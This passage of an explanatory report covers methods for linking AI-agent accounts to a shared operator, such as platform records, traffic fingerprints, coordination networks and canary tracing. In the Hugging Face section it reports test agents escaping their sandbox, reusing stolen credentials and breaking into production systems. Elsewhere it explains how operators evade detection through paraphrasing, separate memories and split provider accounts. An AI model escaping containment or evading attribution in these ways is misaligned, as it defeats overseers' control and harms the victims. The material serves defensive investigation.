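Facts that agents let slip could be far more useful. Luo and colleagues had a language model search the posts for personal information about owners that wasn't in the agent's public biography. It flagged 34.6% of the agents with high confidence, and a manual check found that about 12% of such flags on posts were wrong. Three quarters of the flagged posts mentioned the owner's work, and about a quarter mentioned a location. One agent posted that it reported each morning on the App Store ranking of its owner's ski-tracking app, which might well be enough to identify him. Lermen's pipeline extracts this kind of detail. Some of the details may be false, though, because the manual check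 didn't test whether the posts' claims about owners were true.

The declared owner of a Moltbook agent doesn't reliably show who operates it, because one person can claim each agent from a different throwaway Twitter account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only eight of 106,916 linked Twitter accounts had more than one agent. They concluded that the site had no coordinated operators with many agents, but the count can't establish that. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 30.9% of owner accounts had no followers, and that 31% of 22,020 agents belonged to groups with the same base name, including 167 called some version of "coalition_node". The database that Wiz found had about 88 agents per human owner, which is also hard to reconcile with one owner per agent. Anyone who tested a linking method against these Twitter accounts would count some correct links as errors.

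### What might survive a change of persona

An operator can change an agent's name and manner in a few lines of text, but keeping two agents from knowing the same things takes more care. If kestrel-dev and pmarsh have the same standing instructions or read the same memory files, they may return to the same side issues or repeat a detail that Ines never made public.

A shared mistake can suggest a shared author. Suppose kestrel-dev's rebuttal and the Dana Holt post both falsely claim that Ines rejected a similar fix in 2023. Two strangers are unlikely to invent the same event, but Dana Holt could have copied it from the public rebuttal, or both could have used a model that tends to make this mistake. Ines can check which text came first. She can also ask a few popular models, several times each, whether she has rejected a similar fix. If they often produce the same false event, the match is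 weak evidence of a shared operator.

Recurring topics are useful evidence mainly when they appear outside the dispute. Everybody in the thread is discussing dates, so that similarity doesn't help identify a shared author, but an interest in the same obscure ski app on two other sites would be worth following up. A careful operator can remove many of these traces by using separate memory files and having another model paraphrase each text. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* recommends paraphrasing to hide which model wrote something.

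No one appears to have published a test of whether any of these methods can link agents that share an operator. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) leaves to later work even the simpler question of whether a Moltbook account keeps a consistent style, though Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that many do. A fair test would need operators who each run several agents with different personas. It would also need unrelated operators who use the same model to discuss the same subject, because a program would be most likely to link their accounts by mistake. Without such a test, nobody can tell Ines how often a match between two accounts like kestrel-dev and pmarsh would be wrong.

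## Account records and coordinated activity

The code host that Ines uses can compare kestrel-dev and pmarsh without reading what they wrote, because it has records of how each account signed up, where its connections came from and which programs acted for it. Giving an agent a new persona doesn't change any of these. Ines can't see the records, but she can see when the accounts act, what they act on and whether they support each other.

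### Records that only the platform holds

A platform collects information whenever somebody opens an account, logs in, connects a program or pays.

| Record | What a match suggests | How unrelated accounts can match |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details, such as a recovery email address or phone number | One person set up both accounts | An employer or school registers accounts for many people |
| Network (IP) address, the number that identifies an internet connection | Both accounts used one connection | A household, an office or a cloud company's customers share an address |
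| Browser and device traits, such as version, screen size and fonts | Both accounts used one machine | Common phones and standard virtual machines look alike |
| Access tokens, secret strings that let a program act for an account | One party can act as both accounts | A service acts for many customers, or a thief has collected tokens |
| Payment card | One person pays for both accounts | A company card pays for many employees |

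The strength of a match depends on how many unrelated accounts would also match. A recovery phone number that appears on two accounts and nowhere else is strong evidence that one person set them up. A shared browser version is almost no evidence, because millions of people use the same one. A shared payment card is among the best evidence, but free accounts on a code host may have no card on record.

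A home internet address usually leads to one household, but agents often run on rented servers, where addresses are a less reliable sign of whether accounts share an operator. Two unrelated operators may connect through the same cloud company's gateway, or one may receive an address that the other recently gave up. If both use a hosted agent that runs on its maker's servers, a code host may see only the maker's addresses. A single operator may also have a different address for every account because each agent runs on its own virtual machine for ordinary technical reasons.

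Proxies relay traffic, so a site receives the proxy's address instead of the visitor's. Matching addresses can therefore link unrelated accounts, because many customers can share one exit address, and it can miss related accounts, because one customer can use several. The suspected Wikipedia agent HermeneuticMind used residential proxies, so its addresses would have pointed to homes whose occupants probably had nothing to do with it.

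Common agent software has a similar effect on device traits. Two OpenClaw users who follow the same installation guide may have the same operating system, browser version and settings, and so look like one person using one machine. An operator who runs OpenClaw on a laptop and another tool in the cloud will look like two people.

### Shared programs and stolen tokens on GitHub

A case from July 2026 shows how investigators use such records. *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026), from the monitoring and security software company Datadog, describes several overlapping campaigns that mapped companies' repositories and staff through GitHub's API, its interface for programs. The analysis does not establish that language models ran the accounts involved, so the case is useful as an example of the investigators' method.

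Since October 2025, Datadog has counted more than 50 "ghost" accounts in this activity. Their owners had created them two to five years earlier and left them idle. Each then sent requests about many organisations for one to three weeks and stopped. Some had clearly related names, such as lolo-orb, lulu-orb and ruru-orb. They also shared user-agent strings, the labels that programs of any kind use to identify themselves to a server. Most of the requests were for public data and looked ordinary individually.

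Another campaign used access tokens that belonged to legitimate GitHub users. Dozens of their accounts requested private code from a single organisation within a few minutes, but the requests failed. The label of the program making the requests changed from GitHub-Commit-Fetcher/1.3 to 1.4 in late December 2025 and to GitHub-Event-Fetcher/2.2 in January. The campaign ran on servers from a hosting company that had been repeatedly reported for abuse.

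The timing, label and host together make it likely that one party was using all those tokens. The account owners were victims of the theft, so the link is not evidence that they were working together. A platform that acts on such a link should cancel the tokens and warn the owners, but it might reasonably suspend the ghost accounts.

None of these clues would be enough alone, because a program's author can give it any label and a hosting company has many customers. Datadog warns that companies' own legitimate tools increasingly have labels like the suspicious ones. It also concludes that the activity as a whole did not come from a single actor, even though the campaigns look alike.

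Datadog has a commercial interest in the subject, and its article ends with searches that customers can run in its product. The article doesn't report how often those searches flag innocent programs, or how Datadog confirmed the ghost accounts. The analysis shows that a long record helps. In one of the rare cases where somebody got into a private repository, Datadog already knew both accounts from earlier failed attempts.

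Organisations that use GitHub can obtain some of these logs themselves. GitHub records the IP address when an account accesses a private resource, but the logs leave out location data for requests to public ones. Ines's library is public, so even with such logs she probably couldn't compare the addresses behind kestrel-dev and pmarsh.

### Identifying agents from network traffic

Encryption hides the content of network traffic but leaves the size and timing of the packets visible. A website's operator can also see how each visitor's software sets up the connection. Researchers have used both kinds of information to identify agents.

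Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, studied what a website can learn about its visitors. They built a site with seven test pages and sent six web agents through it 30 times each. The agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. For comparison, they recorded 30 people and three ordinary web crawlers. They trained a program to recognise the visitor from four kinds of evidence.

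| Evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Encryption settings that the browser offers when it connects | 0.744 |
| Headers, the descriptive lines sent with each request | 0.790 |
| Timing of requests | 0.852 |
| Mouse, keyboard and other behaviour on the page | 1.000 |

The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical encryption settings and headers, and the program's F1 score for Gemini was zero when it used either one alone. One of the clearest differences in encryption settings probably came from the machines the agents ran on, because their browser prefers a different encryption method depending on whether the processor has special hardware for it. Two agents with the same preference may therefore be separate agents running on similar machines.

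The perfect score for behaviour is unlikely to be repeated on a code host. Kang and colleagues designed the pages to bring out differences between agents, and for each test run the program already had data from 29 other runs of the same agent on the same pages. They didn't test later versions of the agents. Behavioural evidence also depends on browser activity such as mouse movements, which an agent doesn't produce when it submits code through GitHub's API.

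The comparison to humans has another problem. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them use a laptop belonging to the research team, so the program could have learned to recognise that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might identify the source of the traffic, the F1 score for identifying humans from encryption settings fell from 0.966 to 0.836, but behaviour alone still separated everyone perfectly.

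Other studies examine traffic between a user and an AI service. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes AgentPrint, a neural network that recognises agents from encrypted traffic, and presents this as a privacy risk to users. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives AgentPrint's F1 score as 0.866. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses 176 statistics, such as packet length and arrival time, to distinguish ten downloadable language models.

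These methods require an observer on the network path, such as an employer who monitors office traffic. GitHub isn't on the path between kestrel-dev's machine and its model provider. Even an observer there would learn only which agent or model was in use. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists the inability to attribute activity to a user among the drawbacks, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their program would treat two agents with identical back ends as one system.

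The observer may also learn about the content of responses, which isn't needed for linking. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites earlier work in which researchers inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's encrypted responses and reconstructed 27% of them. No published study appears to test traffic fingerprints on coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex.

### How Wikipedia investigates sockpuppets

Volunteers on English Wikipedia routinely combine private records with public evidence, without publishing the records. Suppose kestrel-dev and pmarsh were Wikipedia accounts, and pmarsh had backed kestrel-dev in a dispute over an article.

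A Wikipedia editor who suspects that two accounts are connected opens a case on a public page under the older account's name. The evidence is mainly diffs, which are links that show exactly what an edit changed. In *How to file a good SPI*, an essay on sockpuppet investigations, the editor Blablubbs prefers two diffs and a short explanation to a long description of somebody's behaviour without links. Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page forbids editors to post emails, logs or other private information, and they must send it to the investigators privately.

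The editor can also request a lookup with CheckUser, a tool that shows the IP addresses and browser details behind an account's recent activity. Only a small group of vetted volunteers may use it. According to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases, a clerk first endorses or declines the request. Anyone can ask the clerk to reconsider. If the clerk declines, or nobody requested a lookup, administrators decide the case on the other evidence.

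After a lookup, the CheckUser posts a graded finding and normally keeps the addresses private. The main grades run from "confirmed" through "likely", "possible" and "unlikely" to "unrelated", with "inconclusive" for data that can't settle the matter. If kestrel-dev and pmarsh had repeatedly used the same home connection and browser within minutes of each other, the finding might be "confirmed". If both came from a busy mobile network, it might be "possible". If they shared only a large cloud company, "inconclusive" would probably be fairer.

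An administrator considers this finding alongside the accounts' behaviour before blocking anyone. Wikipedia permits some uses of a second account, so even a confirmed link doesn't prove a violation. The grades matter because wrongly blocking an editor as a sockpuppet does harm that is hard to repair.

Wikipedia's software logs every CheckUser lookup, which lets other CheckUsers review it. A January 2022 version of the *Data retention guidelines* of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, refers to a 90-day limit on keeping data. Once the data is gone, nobody can run a useful lookup on an account that has stopped editing. Blablubbs therefore tells editors who report the return of a long-inactive user to prepare a case that doesn't depend on technical evidence.

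Deleting login records after 90 days protects ordinary users, but some campaigns take longer to discover. The accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils attracted wide suspicion only after nearly two years, long after a service with this limit would have deleted the relevant records.

Public activity records can outlast the account that created them. In early 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, whose profile claimed it was an AI agent, opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments in nine repositories over a few days. Datadog, which owned one of the repositories, found that GitHub's API still returned the account's full activity log after the account had disappeared. Ines shouldn't count on that, so it would be safer to save links and copies of the contacts when they arrive.

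GitHub has the data for a similar comparison but doesn't run public cases of this kind. If Ines reports kestrel-dev and pmarsh, one of the accounts may disappear without her learning whether GitHub found a link between them or acted for another reason.

### Patterns that anyone can see

Without access to private records, Ines can still look for patterns in what the accounts do. Two accounts created on the same day, shortly before they took the same side in a dispute, are more suspicious than two with long, separate histories. Accounts are also more likely to share a controller if they are active at the same hours, turn up in the same unrelated projects, endorse each other, or reply to each other within minutes.

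All of these patterns have innocent explanations. New accounts also appear together when a dispute goes viral. An agent's active hours may reflect when the people it answers are active, as Shambaugh suspected of crabby-rathbun. Colleagues endorse each other's work and follow the same projects. Openly labelled review tools routinely reply within minutes.

*An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) measured how common such patterns are among sockpuppets in the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN, Fox News and the entertainment site A.V. Club. The data came from Disqus, which ran the comment sections, and covered 62.7 million posts by 2.9 million accounts, with an anonymised IP address for each post.

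The researchers had no list of known sockpuppets, so they made one from the records. They first removed the most-used 5% of IP addresses and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses, because a national proxy or an office network can make strangers look connected. They then linked two accounts if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. This produced 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups. They defined a sockpuppet as any account whose owner has another one, so some were not deceptive.

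The same filter would probably work less well for agents. Removing the busiest cloud gateways and proxies would prevent many false links, but it would also exclude many of the accounts that an investigator wants to compare.

Members of a sockpuppet pair voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 times for random pairs of ordinary users. The less active account voted for the main one about three times as often as the main one voted for it. In discussions, one account tended to agree with the other in about 30% of cases, argued against it in 10%, and did neither in 60%. An investigator who looks only for endorsements like pmarsh's would miss most such pairs.

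The owners also seem to have taken more care over what other users could see. Compared with random pairs, the sockpuppets' public display names were 25% more similar, while their private email addresses were 50% more similar. This suggests that a platform's sign-up records can reveal links that public profiles don't.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a program to recognise sockpuppets. Given a known sockpuppet and two candidates, one of which had the same owner, it identified the match with an AUC of 0.91. Using only measurements of activity, such as how many discussions the two accounts shared, it achieved 0.86. Recognising a sockpuppet was much harder without a known account to compare it with, and the AUC was only 0.68.

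The figure of 0.91 needs some caution because the researchers used shared discussions and close timing to decide which accounts were sockpuppets, so it partly reflects their definition. The data also excluded sockpuppets whose owners never used the same address for both accounts. Votes were not part of the definition, so the voting result is better evidence, although accounts that meet more often also have more chances to vote for each other. Choosing between two candidates is also much easier than searching for pmarsh among all the accounts on GitHub.

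### From pairs to coordination networks

Comparing accounts by hand becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, automated the search by turning shared behaviour into a network. Their method needs no list of known sockpuppets, and the version that they used for retweets (reposts of other people's messages on Twitter) has five steps:

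1. Choose a behaviour that independent accounts would be unlikely to share, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge. For retweets, the minimum was ten.
2. Make a matrix with one row per account and one column per action, and enter how often each account performed each action.
3. Weight the entries so that popular actions count for less.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of rows, and keep the pairs with the highest values. The researchers kept the top 0.5%.
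5. Draw a line between the accounts in each remaining pair. Accounts that connect to each other, directly or through other accounts, form a group for a person to inspect.

Suppose that a month after the dispute, kestrel-dev, pmarsh and a third account, rvasquez, have commented on bug reports in four projects. To keep the numbers small, this invented example ignores the minimum of ten actions.

| Account | Ines's library | Calendar app | Time-zone tool | Invoice program |
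|---|---|---|---|---|
| kestrel-dev | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| pmarsh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rvasquez | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The weighting is called TF-IDF. A common version is

weight = count × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number of accounts that performed the action. All three accounts commented in Ines's library, so that column is multiplied by ln(3/3) = 0 and drops out. This makes sense, because everyone in the comparison was there. Two accounts commented in each of the other projects, so those columns are multiplied by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

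The 0.41 appears in every remaining entry and cancels out of the cosine similarity, which leaves

- kestrel-dev and pmarsh: (2×1 + 1×1 + 0×1) / (√5 × √3) ≈ 0.77
- pmarsh and rvasquez: (1×0 + 1×0 + 1×2) / (√3 × √4) ≈ 0.58
- kestrel-dev and rvasquez: 0.

A top 0.5% cutoff would be meaningless with only three pairs, so suppose the threshold is 0.7. Only the line between kestrel-dev and pmarsh remains, so they form a group of two. If the threshold is 0.5, the line between pmarsh and rvasquez also remains, which puts all three accounts in one group, even though kestrel-dev and rvasquez have nothing in common outside Ines's library. A large group can therefore contain many accounts with no direct evidence linking them.

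The similarity of 0.77 measures how much the accounts' activity overlaps. It doesn't mean there is a 77% chance that they share an operator, since an interest in calendars could explain the overlap. A method that keeps a fixed percentage of pairs will always return some "most suspicious" pairs, even on a site where nobody is coordinating.

Pacheco and colleagues applied versions of the method to five sets of Twitter data. In one, they looked for accounts that had used the same username, which Twitter users can change, and found 23 that took a single name within five days. Another version linked accounts that posted the same images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They found 315 accounts in three groups, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

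The most relevant result for agents comes from the 2018 US midterm elections, where the researchers linked accounts that posted the same sequence of hashtags in one day. The largest group on the day they illustrate had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that posted a message to Donald Trump on its users' behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. The accounts were acting together, but the app could have had hundreds of separate users. A popular agent tool with default instructions could produce a similar group on GitHub, and an investigator who attributed the whole group to one operator would wrongly link nearly every pair of accounts.

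The researchers caution that the method doesn't establish who is behind a group, whether the accounts are automated, or whether they mean harm. In two of the three datasets where they could check, a separate bot detector rated most of the flagged accounts as more like humans than bots. They set their thresholds to limit false positives, so the method misses some coordinated accounts. In future work, they planned to shuffle the data at random to see how much similarity arises by chance, which would address the problem with fixed percentages.

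### Fake stars on GitHub

Researchers have also searched for coordinated accounts on GitHub itself. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) studies stars, which users give to projects they like and others treat as a sign of quality. Merchants sell stars in batches, often of 50 or 100.

The program StarScout searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. In one, an account stars a single project and does almost nothing else. The other, called lockstep, involves at least 50 accounts and ten projects, where each project receives stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. StarScout finds lockstep groups with an algorithm Facebook had used against fake likes.

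StarScout flagged about 6 million stars as suspected fakes. Some went to popular projects that had probably not bought any, and the researchers think the fake accounts starred these projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects with an unusual spike, where suspected fake stars made up more than half of one month's total. That left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

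The researchers tested StarScout on a known campaign that had promoted malware with fake stars. It found 81% of the campaign's 847 projects and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. The researchers could not directly measure how many flagged accounts were innocent, so they checked how many no longer existed. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged projects and 57% of a sample of the flagged accounts were gone, compared with about 5% and 4% in random samples. This supports the method, especially for projects. The accounts that survived may have been innocent or just better disguised.

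A lockstep pattern also leaves unclear who is linked to whom. The accounts may all belong to one merchant, or to real people who trade stars with each other. The projects that received the stars may have unrelated owners who bought from the same merchant. If Ines found that kestrel-dev's project and a stranger's project had suspicious stars from the same accounts, that would at most be evidence of a shared supplier.

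Hao He and colleagues say that their evidence isn't enough to justify taking down a project or account, which would usually require non-public records such as IP addresses. They add that even if StarScout were right about 99% of projects, it would wrongly flag about 180 of them.

### Accounts that run on language models

Some of these signals worked because realistic activity used to take effort. In He's data, 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns did almost nothing except star projects, and few wrote comments or opened pull requests. A language model can do both with little effort, so an account it controls doesn't need to look empty.

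No controlled test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well the older methods work on such accounts. The evidence consists of individual cases that people happened to notice.

*The Web of Slop*, by a maintainer of MCP Gateway, describes two accounts with no history in the project that commented on the same issue within a few days. Each approved of the approach, identified a gap, recommended its own product to fill it, and ended with a tidy summary. Each had made similar pitches in several other AI projects.

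The writer suspects that AI produced the comments, and their repeated structure makes that plausible. That structure is weaker evidence of a shared operator, because the accounts promoted different products. Two companies could have given the same model similar instructions, or the model could have produced the same sales pitch without such instructions.

In the other case, an account posted a detailed technical proposal in a Kubernetes project and cited four implementations of it. Three were by the same person under two company names. A second account, which had written the fourth, joined the discussion within hours to endorse the proposal and offer to work on it. Both accounts were active in many of the same projects and referred to each other's work. The proposer's account dated from mid-2025 and had more than a hundred followers and dozens of repositories.

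The followers and repositories made the proposer look established, and the comments were technically accurate. Someone who checked could still see the overlapping targets and quick endorsement. Pacheco's method is designed to detect these patterns, but they could equally come from two founders who have agreed to promote each other. The maintainer offers no account records or admission that would show which explanation is correct.

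The invented endorser in AISI's tests was a new account that replied quickly, so it fit the older pattern, and in that case the link was real. Creation dates would have helped less with Datadog's ghost accounts, which were years old before anyone used them.

These cases suggest that a long history and competent comments are no longer good evidence that an account is independent. Shared targets and mutual support may still be worth checking, but agents can show both without having a common operator. If many people run the same software to search GitHub for new bug reports about dates, their agents will repeatedly post in the same threads, and some will reply within minutes of each other. A network built from those replies would group the agents by the software's search settings.

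*The Web of Slop* describes how its writer's team avoids part of this problem by judging each account separately. When a newcomer promotes a product, the team checks where else the account has commented, and hides the comment as spam if the same pitch appears in dozens of projects. The team can do this without knowing whether the account has a partner.

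## Tracing an agent through its model provider

Even if the code host confirms that kestrel-dev and pmarsh share a controller, it has no records for the Dana Holt blog. The model provider's logs might cover all three names, but someone would first have to find the right sessions. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, two well-equipped companies took days to solve a similar problem.

### How two investigations met

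Agents escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained internet access on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's production systems on 11–13 July. According to a later timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions.

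These records didn't show whose agents they were. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but wrote that it didn't know which model the system used. The model could have been a hosted one or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

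On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. According to OpenAI, this match suggested a possible connection. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server, which made the connection much more convincing. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

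The companies made the link nine days after the compromise began, by comparing distinctive strings that both had found. This was partly luck, because the agents had left the credentials where OpenAI's staff looked. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

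OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, so once it recognised its own agents, it did not need to identify a customer. A provider that received a complaint from Ines would still have to find the right customer account.

### The canary protocol

In a paper first posted in May 2026 and since revised, Chocron and colleagues propose creating the shared string on purpose. They call it a canary, meaning distinctive content that someone places where an agent will read it in order to search the provider's logs for it later. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, runs the procedure on the victim's behalf.

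1. Plant: the authorised party chooses canaries and puts them in content that the agent is expected to read.
2. Ask: it notes when the agent read them and sends the canaries, with a narrow time window, to each participating provider.
3. Search: each provider checks the inputs of every session that was active in the window.
4. Return: the provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result to the authorised party for investigation or legal process.

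Planting a canary is simple if the agent answers messages. Otherwise the authorised party has to guess where the agent will go next, and it learns nothing if it guesses wrong. An agent that keeps returning to one person or discussion is among the easier targets, so a reply in kestrel-dev's own thread would be a sensible place to start.

The simplest canary is a lexical canary, an exact string such as a reference code in a support message. Any passage of the agent's input can also serve as one if it is long enough to be unique within the window, so a comment Ines has already posted may work. If she posted a distinctive comment at 14:00 and kestrel-dev answered it at 14:02, the code host's abuse team could ask providers to search for her wording.

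An exact string can be lost when ordinary software summarises a page or transcribes a call before the model receives it. A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as its topic, tone or layout, and is meant to survive a change of wording. The provider detects it with a trained classifier. Since many unrelated sessions share any one property, the protocol looks for a combination. The authorised party draws a secret set K of k properties from a longer list. If F is the set of properties that the provider detects in a session, the session matches when

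|F ∩ K| ≥ m,

which means that at least m of the k drawn properties are present.

Suppose the list has 30 properties and the abuse team draws five for its reply to kestrel-dev: an impatient tone, a question about an old version, a sports metaphor, an apology and a story about a colleague. The operator can't easily guess which five the team drew, because there are 142,506 possible sets. The team sets m at 3. A session with the impatient tone, the question and the apology matches, but a session with eight properties from the list doesn't match if only two of them are among the five drawn.

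Some sessions will match by accident. If each property occurs independently in 10% of unrelated sessions, the chance that at least three of the five occur is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

If the window contained 10,000 unrelated sessions, about 86 of them would match. Raising m to 4 would cut that to about 5, but would also exclude the session in which the classifier found only three.

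### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the matching in three settings, none of which used a real provider's logs. For communication, they generated 200,000 conversations of 12 messages each and had a language model add canaries to the human side. For the web, they added canaries to 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. For the cyber setting, they had an agent attempt 15 purpose-built hacking challenges. To measure false matches, they ran the search on about 180,000 unmarked conversations, 200,000 unmarked pages and 150 unmarked hacking sessions.

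Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly against operators who weren't trying to avoid them. The search found every code that the researchers had put in a conversation or a hacking challenge. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the code to the model. The paper gives these results for the best eight of 30 codes. Most ordinary page-processing software kept nearly all of the eight, and each got through more than 60% of the time when a language model extracted the page's content first.

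Semantic canaries were less precise. The results below are for five drawn properties. The two resistance columns cover operators who tamper with what their agents read, one for those who don't know the list of possible properties and one for those who do.

| Setting | m | Marked sessions found | Found despite resistance, list unknown | Found despite resistance, list known | Unmarked sessions that match |
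|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Communication | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

A provider searches many sessions to find one. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, a search of 10,000 conversations would return about 150 unrelated candidates along with the right one. A stricter setting, with nine drawn properties and m at 6, found 79.0% of marked conversations and had a false-match rate of 0.20%, which still means about 20 unrelated candidates in 10,000 conversations, or 2,000 in a million. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a list for an abuse team to review. These false-match rates are too high to justify suspending an account because of one semantic match.

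The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more evidence. In the cyber setting, the researchers rejected any marked page on which the classifier detected none of the planted properties, so the count excludes some complete failures. They also acknowledge choosing the classifier's sensitivity for that setting after seeing how different values performed.

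Searching for exact strings looks practical. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching tokens, the units in which models process text, was about twice as fast as searching characters. The amount of searching depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. However, the timing test stopped at 13,000 documents, and the researchers expect providers to have millions of sessions running at once. String searches are easy to divide among machines, so for semantic canaries the bigger expense may be having people review false candidates.

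### What evasion costs the operator

Chocron and colleagues argue that an operator can't avoid semantic canaries without making the agent worse at its task, because the canaries are part of the information the agent needs. Their evidence partly supports this. In conversations with nine drawn properties, an operator who knew the list reduced detection from 100% to 84.7%, but the messages that reached the agent lost about a quarter of their names and numbers. In the cyber setting, the same kind of resistance reduced the share of challenges solved from 39% to 17% with six drawn properties, and from 31% to 9% with seven.

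With five, the agent solved 25.0% of the challenges under resistance instead of 21.4%, but this difference rests on 28 sessions and is probably noise. At the strict settings, an operator would have had to give up 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages or 42.7% of hacking sessions to rule out a match altogether.

The weakest result in the table is the 19.2% for conversations, where resistance defeated most of the canaries. The paper attributes this drop in detection to length, since a short text carries each property in fewer places. It doesn't measure how much resistance hindered the agent at that setting. It acknowledges that its figures for this hindrance come from different settings and don't show how much the agent was hindered for each drop in detection.

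Comments on a code host are short too, and an agent trying to wear Ines down doesn't need to understand her replies very well. It could misread a quarter of the names and numbers and still post another rebuttal, whereas an agent that misreads a hacking challenge fails. The trade-off that Chocron and colleagues describe is therefore probably weaker for harassment than for hacking.

### From one trace to a link between accounts

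The protocol traces one interaction to one session. An investigator could also use it to link accounts by planting one canary for kestrel-dev and a different one for pmarsh. If the provider found both under the same provider account, that would be strong evidence of a shared operator, even if the two agents had different personas and writing styles. A third canary, in a reply to the Dana Holt post, could extend the link to a site whose records the code host can't see.

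This is an inference from how the protocol works. Chocron and colleagues mention operators who run many sockpuppets but don't test whether repeated traces can link them. Their experiments score sessions and assume the provider knows which account each session belongs to. When they searched marked conversations for a secret set other than the one they had planted, with nine properties and m = 5, only 1.9% matched, so the provider would seldom confuse kestrel-dev's canaries with pmarsh's.

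Repeating the procedure would also remove many accidental matches. Suppose the abuse team gets 150 false candidates from one search of 10,000 conversations and searches again the next day with a new secret set. If every account has one session in each window and the errors are independent, only about two false candidates will appear both times. The right account has a 93% chance (0.964²) of appearing both times.

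This calculation does not hold for large customers. An account with 100 sessions in the window has a 78% chance that at least one of them matches by accident (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰), so it would appear in most searches. A provider would need to allow for the number of sessions per account before treating repeated matches as a link. Errors may also recur for other reasons. For example, a customer-service business whose callers are often impatient will keep matching any set that includes an impatient tone.

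A canary in Ines's public thread reaches every agent that reads the thread, including one a bystander has asked to summarise it. Even a perfect match therefore shows only that a session read the comment. To find out whether that session also wrote kestrel-dev's answer, the provider could compare the session's logged output with what kestrel-dev posted. This would be an extra step, because the protocol searches only inputs, and it would be less useful if the operator edited the text before posting.

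For the same reason, the abuse team has to put a canary meant for pmarsh somewhere only pmarsh will look, such as a direct message. If the team put both canaries in the public thread, kestrel-dev's session could read both, and the provider would report a link that the evidence doesn't support.

The account behind a session may also belong to a company that buys model calls in bulk and resells them as part of its own product. Two strangers who use that product could then appear under one provider account. The provider would have to refer the request to the company, which knows its customers. Otherwise, the trace would produce a false link, as Devin's shared login on GitHub can.

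### Operators with several provider accounts

An operator could defeat the simple version of this test by running kestrel-dev through one provider account and pmarsh through another. The provider would find both canaries, but under different accounts, and would have to decide whether the accounts belong together. Like a code host, it can compare payment details, sign-up information and network addresses. Unlike a code host, it can also see each agent's instructions. If agents on both accounts had the same unpublished instructions about Ines, that would be hard to explain as a coincidence. If they only shared a template from an OpenClaw guide, that would be much weaker evidence.

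Providers do make judgements about the actors behind accounts. Chocron and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic report on a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in a campaign against roughly thirty targets. A canary match can't identify such a group because it leads to an account, not to whoever directs its user.

The Hugging Face case shows that actions can be grouped wrongly even with detailed logs. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on one internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator access. The shared key, like the GitHub accounts that AISI's agents reused, did not show that a single agent was responsible.

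If the shared item is public, the actions it links may not even have the same operator. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. As with the stolen GitHub tokens, account records alone would have pointed to the wrong people.

An operator who uses two providers is harder to trace. Chocron and colleagues describe a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer also switched between providers. The protocol sends a request to every participating provider, so each could find its own part of the activity. But linking the two parts would require the providers to compare customer details, which the protocol doesn't provide for. They would need a legal basis for the comparison, and the customer could have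 given each provider a different name.

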